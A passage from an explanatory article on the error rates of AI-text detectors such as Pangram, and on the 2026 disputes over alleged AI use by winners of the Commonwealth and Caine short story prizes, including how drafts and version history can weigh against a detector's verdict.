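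If the detector mislabels 0.4% of such passages and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2% for an essay of five passages and 9.5% for an applicant with five such essays. Both numbers fall within the range in the table. Under the same assumptions, the chance that it would mislabel most passages in an essay is less than 1 in a million. Real mistakes aren't fully independent, because one writer's passages resemble each other, which is presumably why the "AI" label still produced a few false alarms.

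Some of the "mixed" verdicts may have been correct, since applicants could already use grammar and rephrasing software in 2020. The jump between 2021 and 2022 is also too large to be chance, and the 2022 deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release. The researchers assume that few if any applicants used ChatGPT in time. If some did, the 2022 row overstates the false positive rate.

The last two columns also bear on Garland's worry that a detector might keep flagging the same few people. If it had, the share of applicants with a flagged essay would be close to the share of essays flagged, which was 2.8%. If false alarms fell on essays at random, 13.2% of applicants with five essays would have at least one flagged. The actual figure was 11.9%, and the other two years were similarly close to chance. So the false alarms mostly landed on different people, which is reassuring for anyone who fears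 that their style will get them flagged every time.

However, testing a detector on old texts doesn't measure how much AI writing it misses. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of essays that Pangram labeled "mixed" fell from 22.9% to 11.3%, while GPTZero's share hardly changed. Applicants may have switched to newer models that Pangram 3.1 detected less well.

### Correcting a percentage

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them. The flagged share of a collection consists of the AI texts that the detector caught and the human texts that it wrongly flagged. Solving for the true AI share gives

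true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

The table applies this to the three studies. The false positive rate (FPR) comes from the pre-ChatGPT texts, and for simplicity we assume a false negative rate (FNR) of zero, meaning the detector missed no AI text. Any misses would raise the values in the last column.

| | Flagged | Flagged before ChatGPT | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, July 2026 | 10% | About 1% | 9.1% |
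| Newspaper articles, 2025 | 9.1% | 0.10% (opinion pieces) | 9.0% |
| Applicants with an "AI" essay, 2025 | 45.9% | 0.2% to 0.5% | About 46% |
| Applicants with an "AI" or "mixed" essay, 2025 | 63.0% | 6.3% to 11.9% | 58% to 61% |

A researcher can still get a usable estimate from the unreliable "mixed" label by subtracting the false alarms. This assumes that human writing is no easier to mistake for AI writing now than it was in 2021.

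The same arithmetic can't show whether an accused writer's text came from an AI model. In a sample of 10,000 web pages, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 90 false alarms, give or take 9, so a researcher can subtract 90 from the 1,000 flagged pages with some confidence. But nobody can tell which of the flagged pages are the false alarms.

The error rate may also not apply to that writer. Researchers measure it on a random sample, while people usually scan a particular story because it already sounds like AI. Human stories that sound like AI could well have a higher false positive rate than human stories in general, although Pangram passed all the suspicious-looking LessWrong passages that Ruby tried.

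Russell and colleagues open their study with a disclaimer that they "do not assert definitive authorship attributions for any article". In one of their examples, a school official's quote in the *Calexico Chronicle* appears to be AI-generated, though Pangram classifies the rest of the article as human-written. The reporter may simply have copied the quote from an email, so even a correct detection can lead readers to blame the wrong person.

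### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which had drawn 7,806 entries. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. According to Scroll.in, the writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi soon pointed to passages that he considered typical of ChatGPT.

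Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI, ran the story through Pangram's detector on a hunch and got a result of 100% AI, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Nazir denied using AI and said childhood memories had inspired the story.

Pangram itself scanned every regional winner since 2012 and published the results in *AI is writing prize winning fiction*. The detector flagged one of the five stories from 2025 and three of the five from 2026. The article says that Nazir was "not alone in their use of AI", which treats the detector's output as proof. Pangram's founders made a much more careful statement in the earlier newspaper study, which they co-authored.

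*Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and people mocked the magazine for it. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early, because the best general-purpose models can now detect AI text about as well as Pangram. That may be a fair defense of the method, but it doesn't make Claude's answer in May reliable.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, reviewed the winning stories without a detector. Its director-general says in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) that it interviewed all the regional winners about how they worked, and that it examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On 22 June the Foundation announced it was satisfied that AI had not been used to write the winning stories. Nazir then won the overall prize. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir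 wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

Farook gives two reasons for avoiding detectors: they can't provide conclusive evidence on their own, and writers hadn't agreed to have unpublished work run through them. The lack of conclusive evidence is a good reason not to rely on a scan. Lack of consent is a good reason not to scan thousands of entries, but a weak reason not to scan five stories that *Granta* had already put online.

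The Foundation's review and Pangram's scans are very hard to reconcile. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of wrongly flagging three or more of five human stories is about 1 in 100 billion. So either the review missed AI writing, or the detector mistakes some feature of these stories for AI writing and Pangram's advertised error rate doesn't apply to them.

Pangram's best evidence is that it flagged none of the winners from 2012 to 2024, or about 65 stories at five a year. If it tended to mistake prize-winning Commonwealth fiction for AI text, it should have flagged some of those. But the older stories are public, and Pangram may have trained on them. The Foundation's best evidence is that it saw how the writers had worked, which is information no detector has. Its statement doesn't describe what the drafts contained, though, so outsiders have to trust its judgment. Both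 organizations also had a reputation to protect.

### The Caine Prize

A similar dispute followed in October, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". Days later, the journalist Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that the story seemed to be AI-generated. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that Pangram's detector had flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza said the story was entirely his own work and drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic crisis.

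The prize's organizers reviewed the case for a month. They interviewed Kundizeza, examined his drafts and the files' metadata, and established that he had worked on the story for a total of 27 hours, as NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports. They confirmed the award on 11 November.

*The Atlantic* defended its article by telling NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners 100% human. This comparison is sensible, and it makes it less likely that Pangram has a general problem with African prize fiction, but it doesn't rule one out. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 25 stories is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 12% for stories of this kind, and the older winners could have been in Pangram's training data.

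Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, called the accusations racist, and NPR notes that all the authors in this year's literary AI scandals are nonwhite. The evidence that Pangram is biased against nonwhite writers is weak. Most studies of it have found no false alarms on English by non-native speakers, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found no sign that false alarms were more common among international applicants.

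But people choose which stories to scan. If journalists checked 900 human-written stories by African and Caribbean writers and 100 by everyone else, a detector with the same false positive rate for both groups would, on average, produce nine times as many false accusations in the first group. Testing every winner of many prizes would avoid this problem but produce more false accusations in total.

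Even after a successful defense, anyone can paste the story into the detector and get the same result, while very few people have seen the drafts. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram result and treat anyone who disputes it as anti-technology.

### Evidence that can settle a case

Version history is the most useful evidence because it records how a text grew. For a story written over 27 hours, it should show false starts, deleted sentences and moved paragraphs. A single paste of 3,000 finished words needs an explanation, though the writer may have written them in another program. Someone could also retype AI text slowly and add fake revisions, so sensible changes between drafts are stronger evidence than timestamps alone. An interview can then test whether the writer remembers why they made those changes.

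An invented example shows how to weigh a writer's drafts against a detector's verdict. Suppose 10% of the entrants to a prize use AI, and a detector catches 97% of AI stories and wrongly flags 1 human story in 10,000. The odds that a flagged story is AI are about 1,080 to 1. Now suppose the writer produces drafts, and an honest writer is 50 times as likely to have such drafts as one who used AI. The odds fall to about 22 to 1, so the detector is still probably right.

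If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 100 human stories of this kind, the odds that the writer used AI start at about 11 to 1. The same drafts lower those odds to about 1 to 5, so the writer is probably honest. The Commonwealth and Caine disputes depend on how often Pangram errs on new literary fiction and how hard the drafts would be to fake. Neither side has published a measurement of either.

Older work by the same author could help show whether the writer's natural style caused the flag. Russell and colleagues made this comparison with the ten reporters. If Pangram also flags unpublished stories that the writer can show are from before ChatGPT, style is the likely cause. If it flags none of them, style is a less likely explanation, though a writer's style can change. The stories need to be unpublished so that Pangram can't have trained on them.

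Some disputes are about how much AI a writer used. In August 2026 a detector flagged an op-ed by a Berkeley professor as partly AI, and the professor said that the AI had only done editing. Both can be true, because AI editing can leave enough traces for a detector to label the text partly AI. Comparing the draft before AI editing with the published version would show what the AI changed, and the newspaper could then decide whether its rules allowed those changes. Records of the conversation with the AI model would also help, and Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters log their AI use as they write.

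All of this favors writers who keep records of their work, and many honest writers don't. The Caine Prize will now ask for declarations about AI use from shortlisted writers and from the publishers who submit stories. It is easy to sign a false declaration, but asking for one before writers submit would at least warn them to keep their drafts.
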